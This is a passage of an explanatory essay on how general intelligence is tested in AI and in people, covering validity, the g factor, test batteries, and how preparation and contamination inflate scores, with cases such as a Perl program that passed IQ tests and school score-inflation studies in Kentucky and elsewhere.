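# One test or many: how general intelligence is tested in AI, and what preparation does to the evidence

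## What a test score can show about general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century. It is also a goal in artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. Definitions vary, and some scientists reject the idea. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people. Testers can't try a system on every task, so they set a few and infer how it would do on the rest. Researchers disagree about whether passing one test is ever enough to show general intelligence.

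Chess shows why it is difficult to infer general intelligence from success at one task. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but it could not have played draughts (checkers). Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that Deep Blue "only plays chess" and that even a small change to the rules would have required a new system. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up.

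In people, chess skill is weakly correlated with other abilities. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of .24. Correlations here run from 0, where one score doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where it predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 6 per cent. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was .32 among young players and only .11 among adults. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players also score, on average, about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests, equivalent to seven or eight points on an IQ scale.

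François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, offers an explanation for the contrast in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, he observes, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would have worked for other things too. Deep Blue's skill at chess came from its engineers. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task consists of acquiring new skills over a broad range. He also writes that we can "safely assume" a strong human player is intelligent. The weak correlation of .24 is consistent with this, because it reflects differences among people, and nearly all people have the general learning ability that Chollet has in mind. A person's chess rating is therefore good evidence that they have this ability, but poor evidence of how much of it they have.

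### Validity

A test samples a small part of what it is used to judge. A driving examiner, for example, watches half an hour of driving and licenses someone to drive for decades. Psychologists call the soundness of such an inference validity. The joint standards of three American professional bodies, quoted in Shepard (2016), define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Validity is therefore a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, as Messick stressed in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Asking whether a test is valid makes sense only after specifying who is taking it and what the score is supposed to show. Winning a chess match was valid evidence of chess strength for both Kasparov and Deep Blue, but it was some evidence of wider ability only for Kasparov.

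Messick describes two ways an inference from score to ability can fail. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability, or scores may depend on something other than the ability, which can raise or lower them. For example, difficult wording in a science test lowers the marks of poor readers who know the science, and a musician who has already practised the piece set in a sight-reading exam gets a mark that is too high. Messick adds that the evidence for generalising from the tested tasks to the rest is how strongly performance on them correlates with performance on other tasks in the same domain.

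Short tests of people predict performance on very different tasks, even though any single test covers only a small part of the domain of general intelligence. They do so because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. This is a finding about people, and it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

### Why mental tests correlate in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. The correlations ranged from .83 between classics and French to .40 between music and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. Psychologists have since found similar positive correlations in almost every collection of mental tests.

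Spearman proposed that each test score reflects a general factor, or g, common to all the tests, and a factor specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If two tests share only g, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, classics had a loading of .96 and French had a loading of .88, so the predicted correlation was .84, close to the observed .83. For music and pitch, the predicted correlation was .43 and the observed correlation was .40. Later researchers found that similar tests, such as two verbal ones, correlate more strongly than this model allows, so current models place a layer of broad abilities between g and the individual tests. The general factor still typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

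A statistical factor is not yet an explanation. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set out three candidates:

- A single attribute of the mind influences all the scores, much as the temperature influences every thermometer in a room. The trouble is that after a century psychologists still do not agree on what the attribute is.
- Any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap makes their scores correlate. Critics reply that some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly.
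- Abilities help each other to grow. Language supports reasoning, for instance, and reasoning supports language. Van der Maas and colleagues, who favour this account, show mathematically that such mutual help produces positive correlations even if no common cause exists at the start. In that case g resembles an economic index, which summarises an economy without driving it.

Testing a machine does not require settling this dispute. All three explanations appeal to how human minds are built or how they develop, and a program that reaches its answers another way may lack the common attribute, the shared processes and the childhood development. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that psychologists devise and calibrate human tests for a human population, and that the same score need not measure the same thing outside it. Only data from AI systems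 can show whether their scores on different benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) correlate as human scores do.

### One good test or several ordinary ones

Raven's Progressive Matrices is the favourite candidate for a single test that could stand in for all the others. Each item is a pattern of abstract shapes with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. The items require no vocabulary and hardly any schooling. The test's loading on g is among the highest known, at around .80.

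Raven's loading of .80 on general intelligence (g) means that g accounts for 64% of the variation in Raven's scores (.80 squared). The rest comes from skill at this type of puzzle and from chance. An individual's score can therefore differ considerably from their standing on g. If someone's Raven's score corresponds to an IQ of 130, the best estimate of their standing on g is 124, and about a third of people with the same score will be more than nine points above or below that estimate.

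Several mediocre tests together can measure g better than Raven's does. The average loading of mental tests is about .60. If what is specific to each test is unrelated to what is specific to the others, these parts partly cancel when the tester adds up the scores, while the common part accumulates. Four tests with loadings of .60 then give a total that correlates .83 with g, and ten give .92. Van der Maas and colleagues write that quantity can make up for quality in this kind of measurement. This is the main reason psychologists still use a test battery, a set of different tests that the same person takes and the tester interprets together.

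The tests in a battery do have to differ from one another. An earlier study had found that the general factors from three batteries correlated completely, and *Still just 1 g* (2008) compared the factors from five. One of the five was a version of the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose four subtests were all Raven's-type matrix puzzles. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) reports that its general factor correlated as low as .77 with those of the other batteries, whereas batteries of eleven or more tests agreed almost perfectly. Four matrix tests all draw on the same specific skill, so adding up their scores does not remove its influence. With broad batteries, the exact choice of tests matters much less. *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests* (Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) reports five correlations between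 the general factors of commercial tests, the lowest of which was .89.

These figures are also the best argument for using a single test. Among people who have not practised, one well-chosen test provides most of the information about g that a full set of tests would, in a fraction of the time.

### Three kinds of preparation

The condition that test-takers have not practised matters a lot. Chollet notes that psychologists assume people do not train for intelligence tests. If somebody coaches a candidate for every test in a battery, the errors all raise the scores, so they no longer cancel out, however many tests the battery has. The preparation effect is the part of a score that comes from practice or training aimed at that test or its format.

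Training on one task can improve performance on another, which psychologists call transfer. Transfer is near when the two tasks are alike and far when they are not. Sala and Gobet give driving a different model of car as an example of near transfer, and use mathematics and Latin to illustrate subjects far enough apart for far transfer. Near transfer is common, but far transfer is rare. Children who received chess lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation on cognitive and academic measures, but only one of the studies gave the comparison group another activity, and in that study the gain was only a tenth of a standard deviation. Sala and Gobet conclude that clever people are more likely to take up chess and excel at it, and that there is little evidence that chess makes people cleverer. A task can therefore be a fair indicator of general ability in people who took it up on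 their own, but a bad one once people train on it to look able.

Three kinds of preparation can raise a test score, and they affect later scores differently. A candidate may have seen the questions, an advantage that disappears when the tester writes new ones, even in the same format. The corresponding problem in AI is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions developers cannot see until the system has its score. A candidate may instead have practised the format, including its layout, its typical tricks and the few rules used to generate the items. This advantage survives new questions but disappears on an adjacent task, which needs a similar ability but differs in content, format or rules. Finally, the candidate may have learned the underlying ability, which is the only one of these gains the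 tester wants to measure and which carries over to the adjacent task as well.

The line between preparation and ability is not always clear, because someone who practises enough different formats may acquire the ability being tested. With machines, the developer can also prepare on the system's behalf. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations new to the system from situations new to both the system and its developer. A held-out test in a familiar format guarantees only that the questions are new to the system, since the developer may have spent a year working on that type of question.

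### Four ways to arrange the testing

What a single test can show about general intelligence depends on whether the test-taker or its developer could have prepared for it. Adding more questions of the same type doesn't solve this problem, because the same practice helps with a thousand questions as with fifty.

A battery of tests guards against measuring too narrow a range of skills. Testers can read the results as a total or as a profile of separate scores. In a total, as Messick remarks, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, while a profile lets testers set a minimum for each. A battery is poor protection against preparation if its contents are public. In Chollet's view, a longer list of tasks known in advance measures more skills rather than intelligence.

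In serial testing, designers build or reveal each new test after a system has passed the last one. AI researchers have come to test this way without quite planning to; Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle of "challenge-solve-and-replace". The advantage is that nobody can train on a test that does not exist yet. But designers tend to choose tasks that current systems fail, so a low score on the newest test is partly a result of that choice.

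Paired testing, also called dual testing, means giving a test-taker a second test of the same ability, without preparation, and comparing the two scores. It is the most direct way to estimate a preparation effect. The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, and the simplest way to check this is to give both to people who have practised neither.

### What passing and failing show

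A test is necessary for general intelligence if anything with general intelligence would pass it. Failing such a test rules general intelligence out, but passing doesn't prove it. A test is sufficient if only something with general intelligence could pass it, so passing is proof, but failing leaves the question open. Championship chess is neither necessary nor sufficient, since almost every human would lose to Kasparov, while Deep Blue beat him without general intelligence. People once thought chess was sufficient. The historian Thomas Haigh says in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* that chess looked like a good test of machine intelligence in the 1950s, but by the 1970s it was clear that the techniques behind the stronger programs had nothing to do with general intelligence.

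Tests that every generally intelligent system would pass seem easier to find, but many proposed tests don't meet that standard. One proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is that a machine should enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A paralysed person could not do this, despite having general intelligence. A low score therefore needs as much scrutiny as a high one, because it may be caused by something other than a lack of the ability being tested.

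A pass is stronger evidence of general intelligence when a narrow system, or one trained specifically for the test, would be unlikely to pass, and a failure is stronger evidence against it when a general system would be unlikely to fail. Requiring a system to pass all of several tests makes a lucky or narrow success rarer, but it also gives a capable system more chances to fail for an irrelevant reason. A system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

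## A short computer program that passed IQ tests

Nobody designed chess to measure intelligence, so Deep Blue's victory leaves open whether a narrow program could do well on tests that were. In July 2003 two computer scientists at Monash University in Australia presented a program that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe it as "fairly elementary". It had about 960 lines of code in the programming language Perl, including some comments and blank lines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that it was an undergraduate project and took a quarter of a semester.

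### How the program answered questions

Sanghi and Dowe went through published IQ tests and found that most questions belong to one of about nine types. Their program searches each question for wording typical of one type, such as "next number in the sequence", and then runs the routine for that type. Only two types had a working routine in 2003, but the paper sketches how a routine might work for most of the others.

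| Question type | Example | Method | Working in 2003? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next number or letter in a series | 7 10 13 16 ? | Compare with common kinds of series | Yes |
| Missing number or letter inside a series | 10 20 ? 40 50 | Try a value, then check the whole series | No |
| Letters that complete several words | ma, fa, chara (..) | Search a word list | Mostly |
| Grid of numbers or letters | Each column is double the last | Try arithmetic rules on rows and columns | No |
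| Directions | Three blocks east, turn right, four more: how far from the start? | Track the position, then use Pythagoras's theorem | No |
| Comparisons | A is taller than B, B is taller than C | Build a ranking | No |
| Codes | If KNOW is 20 23 24 32, what is CODE? | Find the rule linking letters to numbers | No |
| Odd one out | Four vegetables and a fruit | Search lists of categories | No |
| Pictures | Next shape in a pattern | None: the program accepts only typed text | No |

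The series routine checks for a short list of patterns: terms that rise by equal steps, terms that are each a fixed multiple of the one before, squares, cubes, terms that are each the sum of the previous two, and some mixtures of these. In the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each term is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. For the word puzzles, the program has a list of 25,143 words. Given "ma, fa, chara", it tries endings until one makes a listed word every time, in this case "de", without any information about what the words mean.

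Sanghi and Dowe did part of the work themselves by retyping most of the questions before entering them. For example, one puzzle asks for letters that end one word and begin another. Tests print it as "wi..nt" (one answer is "se", for "wise" and "sent"), but the program could handle it only as "2-wi-nt". A small change in a question's format was enough to make the program fail. When it could not attempt a question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for random guessing, which is a fifth of a point if there are five options.

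### The scores

Eight of the twelve tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who published IQ tests for readers to take at home. The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on these. It scored 108 on a test by a body called A.C.E., but only 84, 60 and 59 on three tests from the web. Sanghi and Dowe attribute the difference to the tests' content. The program did well on tests that were mostly mathematics, patterns and logic, and badly on tests that needed general knowledge and language. They remark that people often show the reverse.

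The average of 96 therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. If each of the five sources counted once, the average would be 83. Anyone who had seen only one of the Eysenck results would have taken the program for a fairly typical person, but the full list shows a gap of more than 50 points between its best and worst scores. Some of that gap may be due to the tests, since web quizzes may not use the same scale as Eysenck's. Still, the separate scores on several tests gave readers a reason for caution that they could not have got from a single score or the average.

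Dowe and Hernández-Orallo stress that the program passed tests it "had not seen beforehand". The questions may have been new to the program, but its developers knew the formats. All five sources appear in the 2003 paper's list of tests that Sanghi and Dowe had consulted to find the common question types. Chollet warned about this situation, in which developers are familiar with a test that their system has not seen.

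One counterexample is enough to show that a near-average score on an IQ test is not sufficient for general intelligence, and this program is an unusually clear one because anybody can confirm from the code that it does nothing but answer test questions. It is weaker evidence about professional tests, because it never took a supervised battery such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), in which an examiner asks some of the questions in conversation and nobody retypes them for the test-taker.

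### Psychometric AI

Also in 2003, Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that AI should make mental tests its goal. Sanghi and Dowe do not cite them. But *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a later survey that Dowe wrote with Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and others, presents the two papers as opposed approaches. According to the survey, the Perl program was meant to show how easily a machine without intelligence can pass intelligence tests.

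Bringsjord and Schimanski argue that AI researchers have struggled to define intelligence while psychologists have been measuring it for decades. They first define an agent as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have validated. They then widen the list beyond IQ tests to include tests of mechanical ability and creativity, such as one in which people list unusual uses for tin cans. They call building systems that do well on all such tests "psychometric AI".

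*Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) traces the idea, though not the name, to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who suggested in 1973 that researchers build a single program to take a standard intelligence test. Newell required the program to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. Sanghi and Dowe's program does not meet this condition, because they read the instructions themselves and turned them into code.

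An old objection to testing machines this way is that somebody would have to prepare the machine specially for each task. Bringsjord and Schimanski accept this objection to narrow tests, such as a set of geometric puzzles, but not to broad ones. An examiner giving the WAIS might ask why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic, and it is hard to write a routine in advance for every such question.

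Their own robot, PERI, shows how preparation can return even with a broad test. They were working through the WAIS one subtest at a time and had reached the one in which people arrange coloured blocks to match a picture. PERI divided the picture into parts, looked for a block to match each part, and divided more finely if it found none. It found the solution in under a second and then assembled the blocks with a mechanical gripper. This method works for any puzzle of this kind, but it doesn't help a robot answer a question about tyres. A team that continued this way could end up with a robot that passes every subtest by using a separate routine for each.

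Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term "big switch" for that design, in which a small program identifies the problem and passes it to a specialised routine. Very few of the roughly 30 test-taking programs they surveyed attempted more than one kind of test. They recommend using many kinds of problem, generating new questions automatically, and creating new kinds of problem, for example by combining old ones. Bringsjord and Schimanski accept a similar standard in principle, since they say their real challenge is to have PERI pass tests it has never seen.

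Requiring a system to do well on every test has a different weakness. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) points out that some people, such as Stephen Hawking, score poorly on some of these tests. Passing all of them is therefore not necessary for general intelligence, whether or not it would be sufficient.

### Detterman's challenge to Watson

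After IBM's Watson computer won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to test any computer and give it an actual IQ score. He and colleagues who study human intelligence would put together a "unique battery" of tests for it. He doubted that anyone would accept soon.

Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, sets two levels of challenge. At the first, programmers may give the computer data and then add algorithms to organise them. At the second, they must supply all the algorithms before the computer receives any data, and it has to organise the information by itself, as people do. In his view, only a computer that passed the second level could count as truly intelligent.

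Others have restated the levels in terms of what the programmers know about the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the first level as one where the programmer has seen the type of test in advance, and Besold and colleagues describe the second as one where nobody discloses the tests beforehand. These descriptions are close to Detterman's but not equivalent. Fixing the algorithms early prevents programmers from writing a routine for a question they have just seen, but they can still write one for number series, which anyone would expect in an IQ test. Preventing that would require a battery with unfamiliar types of question as well as new questions.

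### "IQ tests are not for machines, yet"

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agree with Detterman that IQ tests are a better guide to machine intelligence than chess or *Jeopardy!*. But they point out that a student project had already produced a program for taking IQ tests eight years before he issued his challenge. They write that such a program would probably excel at a very wide range of IQ tests if it had the budget of Deep Blue or Watson.

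They concede that Detterman's colleagues could easily assemble a battery of tests that the average person passes and the Perl program fails. Programmers would then improve the program, the psychologists would look for harder tests, and the cycle would repeat. They compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Designers choose CAPTCHAs that people can read and current software cannot, and replace them when software can read them too. A battery chosen this way would be good at distinguishing people from that year's machines, but that would not make it a good measure of intelligence.

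Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think that using only the tests that best reflect the general factor in people would also fail. Completing a series is among the tasks most closely tied to the general factor, and it was what the Perl program did best. Reading distorted letters presumably has little to do with the general factor, since people do it without thinking, but computers of the time could not do it.

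Hernández-Orallo had already tried to base a test on mathematics instead of human scores. His C-test consists of series problems, and the difficulty of each is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates the series. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, and the Perl program did slightly better than people on the test.

### Why the same score means different things

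A person's score of 108 on an IQ test helps predict how they will do on tasks that were not on the test, because mental abilities correlate in people. They need not correlate in a purpose-built program. Sanghi and Dowe could have doubled the length of the series routine without improving the program's performance at anything else.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare testing a language model with a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They use a standard model from psychology to make the point precisely. A test-taker's score on item *i* is

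X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the ability that the test is meant to measure, λ_i is the item's loading on that ability, α_i is a baseline that depends on how easy the item is, and ε_i is everything else, including luck. A test measures the same thing in two groups only if members with equal ability have the same spread of scores on every item, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues hold that researchers must check it before they interpret a machine's score as they would a person's.

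Sanghi and Dowe's program shows how the condition fails. It solved most number series but could not attempt any odd-one-out questions. No value of ξ makes that pattern likely in a person, because the same human ability contributes to both. Checking the condition properly requires a population of machines, however, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo objected in 2012 that no natural one exists. Programmers can write a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, so the correlations would depend on which machines the researcher chose to include. The objection is somewhat weaker now that researchers can compare thousands of language models. Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 on one public leaderboard.

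Unlike the Perl program, a language model that solves number series has no routine written for them, and it can also translate a letter or write software. Hernández-Orallo's complaint in his OECD chapter that systems that excel at IQ tests can do nothing else was true of the specialised programs, but not of language models. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) cites evidence that models as early as GPT-4 could solve many of the mathematical, verbal and comprehension problems found in IQ tests.

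Preparation now comes from the training data instead. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence tests have no validity for machines, because the training data include many similar tests and memorising them would be enough for a high score. This goes too far, since memorised answers do not help with new questions. But a model trained on thousands of number series has an advantage over most people on a new one.

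### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much preparation can matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems are general and the rest are narrow. A general system passes any test with probability 0.9. A narrow system passes with probability 0.8 if its developers prepared it for the test, and with probability 0.05 if they did not. A tester who sees only passes and failures wants to know how likely a system that passes is to be general.

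Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are general and 9,900 are narrow. The tester announces the first test in advance, so all the developers prepare for it:

- **One announced test:** 90 general and 7,920 narrow systems pass. The chance that a system that passed is general is 90 out of 8,010, or about 1.1 per cent.
- **Two announced tests:** 81 general and 6,336 narrow systems pass both. The chance rises to about 1.3 per cent.
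- **An announced test, then an unannounced one:** 81 general systems pass both, but only 396 narrow ones do. The chance is 81 out of 477, or about 17 per cent.

The reason is how much more likely a general system is to pass each kind of test than a narrow one. It is only 1.125 times as likely to pass an announced test (0.9 divided by 0.8), but 18 times as likely to pass an unannounced one (0.9 divided by 0.05). Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by the ratio for that test, so passing about 25 further announced tests would provide as much evidence as passing one unannounced test.

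The first test contributes very little to the 17 per cent, since an unannounced test alone would raise the chance from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. In this example, a single unannounced test is much better evidence than a long series of tests that everyone could prepare for.

The result depends above all on the assumption that narrow systems are unprepared for the second test. Keeping the questions secret does not ensure this. If the secret test used familiar formats and narrow systems passed it half the time, the chance after both tests would be only 2 per cent. Narrow systems must also tend to fail the test, which is hard to know in advance. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that some simple algorithms, fixed beforehand, outscored people on a varied set of randomly generated tasks that the algorithms had not met.

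The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so that narrow systems that pass the first test are no more likely than other narrow systems to pass the second. In practice, a routine that gets a system through one announced test will often get it through another, so the second pass adds even less evidence than calculated. The calculation further assumes that every system is either general or narrow, but real systems do not all fit clearly into one group or the other.

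The result also depends on the starting figure of 1 per cent, which might suit an unfamiliar program known only by its test score. For a language model that already does many kinds of work, a tester might start at 50 per cent, and the same two passes, one announced and one not, would raise the chance to about 95 per cent.

Failures can also be misleading, because nine of the 90 general systems that pass the first test fail the unannounced one. A tester who rejected every system that failed would reject those nine along with 7,524 narrow ones.

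## People who practised for one test and then took another

The worked example assumed that narrow systems usually fail a test their developers did not expect. Researchers have studied how much preparation still helps people when the test changes. The preparation in these studies ranges from having taken a test once before to years of drilling at school.

### Taking an ability test again

The mildest form of preparation is having taken the test before. In some settings, as many as a quarter to a half of job applicants and students take an ability test more than once. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, about four points on an IQ scale. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies of 153,185 people, tracked scores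 over as many as four sittings, and found no further gains after the third.

Part of the gain comes from seeing the same questions again. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review of ways to write test questions by computer, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. New questions remove roughly two-fifths of the gain. But if the new questions differ only on the surface, such as a puzzle with the same rule and different shapes, they often remove almost none of it.

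The rest of the gain could be genuine, but a higher score alone doesn't show what caused it. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* (2023) lists the usual explanations: people have improved at the ability itself, learned strategies that work only on this kind of test, or got used to the materials.

If retaking a test battery made people more intelligent in general, their scores should rise most on the subtests that reflect the general factor (g) most closely. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, compared the size of the gain on each subtest with that subtest's loading on g, using 64 studies and 26,990 people. After corrections for statistical artefacts such as unreliable measurement, the correlation was −1.00, so people gained least on the subtests most closely tied to g. A perfect correlation is suspicious in psychology,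 and the corrections partly account for this one. But a real rise in general intelligence should produce a positive correlation, so even a much weaker negative one would be evidence against it.

For *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (2015), Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg looked directly for changes of strategy by recording the eye movements of 35 people who took a hard version of Raven's matrix puzzles twice. Some people scan a puzzle row by row and work out the missing piece before they look at the options, while others glance back and forth between the puzzle and the options. The first approach tends to go with higher scores. Changes in these patterns accounted for about a third of the variation in how much people gained, and once the researchers adjusted for those changes, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant. With only 35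 people, this doesn't prove that nothing else improved. The eye movements also don't establish what caused what, since someone who has come to understand the puzzles better will probably look at them differently too.

Practised scores can still be useful to an employer. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs, whose scores on identical tests rose at the second attempt and again at the third. The scores had become a worse measure of ability, but among the candidates who eventually got in, those who had needed more attempts did better in training. The researchers attributed this to persistence.

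### A school district that changed its test

Schools under pressure to raise their results prepare pupils much more than a few sittings of a test would. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first study to measure score inflation, a rise in scores beyond any rise in what pupils know about the subject. The study took place in a large, poor urban school district in the United States, which the researchers agreed not to name. Teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they faced no formal penalties.

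Until 1986 the district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C. It then switched to another, Test B, of a fairly similar kind. The researchers used the change as follows:

1. They collected the district's own results for third-grade pupils, aged eight or nine, from 1986 to 1990.
2. In 1990 they picked classrooms at random within a sample of schools and divided the schools randomly into groups.
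3. In one group, 840 pupils in 36 schools took the old Test C, for which teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them.
4. Other groups took either a second version of Test B, with the same format, or a new test with the same content as Test B in a different format. The new test included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer.
5. The researchers compared all these results with scores on the district's Test B.

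Scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average in the spring of third grade, when the district gave its tests, and each tenth of a point stands for one month of school.

| Year | Test | Status in the district | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Official test, last year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Official test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Official test, fourth year | 4.3 |
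| 1990 | C | Dropped after 1986 | 3.83, or 3.7 against newer national norms |

The district's published scores fell by half a school year when the test changed, then recovered. Over the four years, the same schools slipped by about four months on Test C. Measured against norms of about the same date, their Test C results were also six months behind their Test B results. The published scores alone would have suggested that mathematics teaching had improved a great deal between 1987 and 1990. The median school scored about 3.7 both times that pupils met an unfamiliar test. The exact match is partly luck, because the two tests use different scales and some of the drop in 1987 came from tougher norms.

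About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so differences between groups of pupils cannot explain the gap between their scores. In mathematics the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and at the 51st on Test C. On the new open-ended test, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower than on Test B, equivalent to seven months of school. Open-ended questions tend to be harder for everyone, so the researchers had also given this test in two districts where Test B was not high-stakes, and had adjusted the scale to allow for the difference.

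The gap varied a lot between schools. One school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B in mathematics, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on Test C, by three months at most. In reading, the new test showed a gap of only three months, and the median pupil did about as well on Test C as on Test B. The district's reading scores had barely risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

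The most obvious objection is that pupils don't try as hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, about 135 pupils took the second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one, and their scores were within one month or two percentile points of their official results. The check is not conclusive, because having just taken Test B could have raised their scores by about as much as low effort lowered them. A change in who attended the schools could also explain the results, although the average share of minority pupils had hardly changed.

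The results for the second version of Test B also depended on the choice of follow-up test. Pupils did as well on new questions in the format they knew as they had on the official ones, so a held-out test of that kind would have shown no problem. Another off-the-shelf multiple-choice test showed a gap of more than half a school year.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the district and the tests are unidentified, and he disputes that high stakes cause inflation. The secrecy does prevent others from checking the data, but Koretz and colleagues say that districts would not have taken part without it, and one withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised. The cause of inflation matters for education policy, but interpreting a score mainly requires knowing how large the inflation is, and a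 single grade in a single district is weak evidence of that.

### Kentucky and Maine

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new state test that consisted mainly of written answers and practical tasks and carried rewards and penalties for schools. The natural comparison is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state, with no consequences for their schools. Kentucky's legislature had required the state test to follow NAEP's frameworks, so the two were meant to cover the same material.

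Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the national NAEP test (Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). After three years, mathematics gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that parents care whether their children can read, and that "the gains in the state test were bogus".

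*Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compares mathematics results from 1992 and 1996. The share of Kentucky eighth-graders who reached the state's "proficient" level rose from 13 to 28 per cent. The share who reached NAEP's "proficient" level, which is defined differently, rose from 14 to 16 per cent.

Their figures for Maine make it unlikely that high stakes are the whole explanation. Maine's state test put less pressure on schools than Kentucky's, yet fourth-graders gained 0.39 standard deviations on it and only 0.03 on NAEP. Both states had moved from a mixture of question types to written answers only, and both linked each year's scores to the year before, a method in which small errors add up. Three-quarters of Maine's fourth-grade gain appeared in 1996, the year after the state changed its format and held its reported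 scores constant. Pupils and teachers may have been getting used to the new format, or the link between the years may have been faulty, and the published scores are compatible with either explanation.

NAEP is an imperfect measure. Lauress Wise examined Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores, which rose by a statistically significant 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. But the share of pupils excluded because of a disability or limited English also rose over that period, from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent, so some of the gain may have come from a change in who took the test.

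Testers would not have found the problem in Kentucky by looking at correlations. Koretz notes that the correlation between scores on the state test and on a test with lower stakes stayed stable while the state scores became severely inflated. If drilling adds ten points to every pupil's score on one test, the gaps between pupils stay the same and the correlation does not change. Correlations can therefore stay high after scores have stopped being a good guide to how much pupils know, so testers also need to compare score levels.

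### How drilling raises scores on unseen questions

Koretz distinguishes two ways that teaching for a test can inflate its scores. One is reallocation, in which teachers spend more time on the topics the test covers and less on the others. For example, New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered an algebra standard about angles six times in four years, but never covered another about representing the same information in different ways. Pupils who concentrate on the first may really understand it, but it would be a mistake to assume that they know the rest of the subject equally well.

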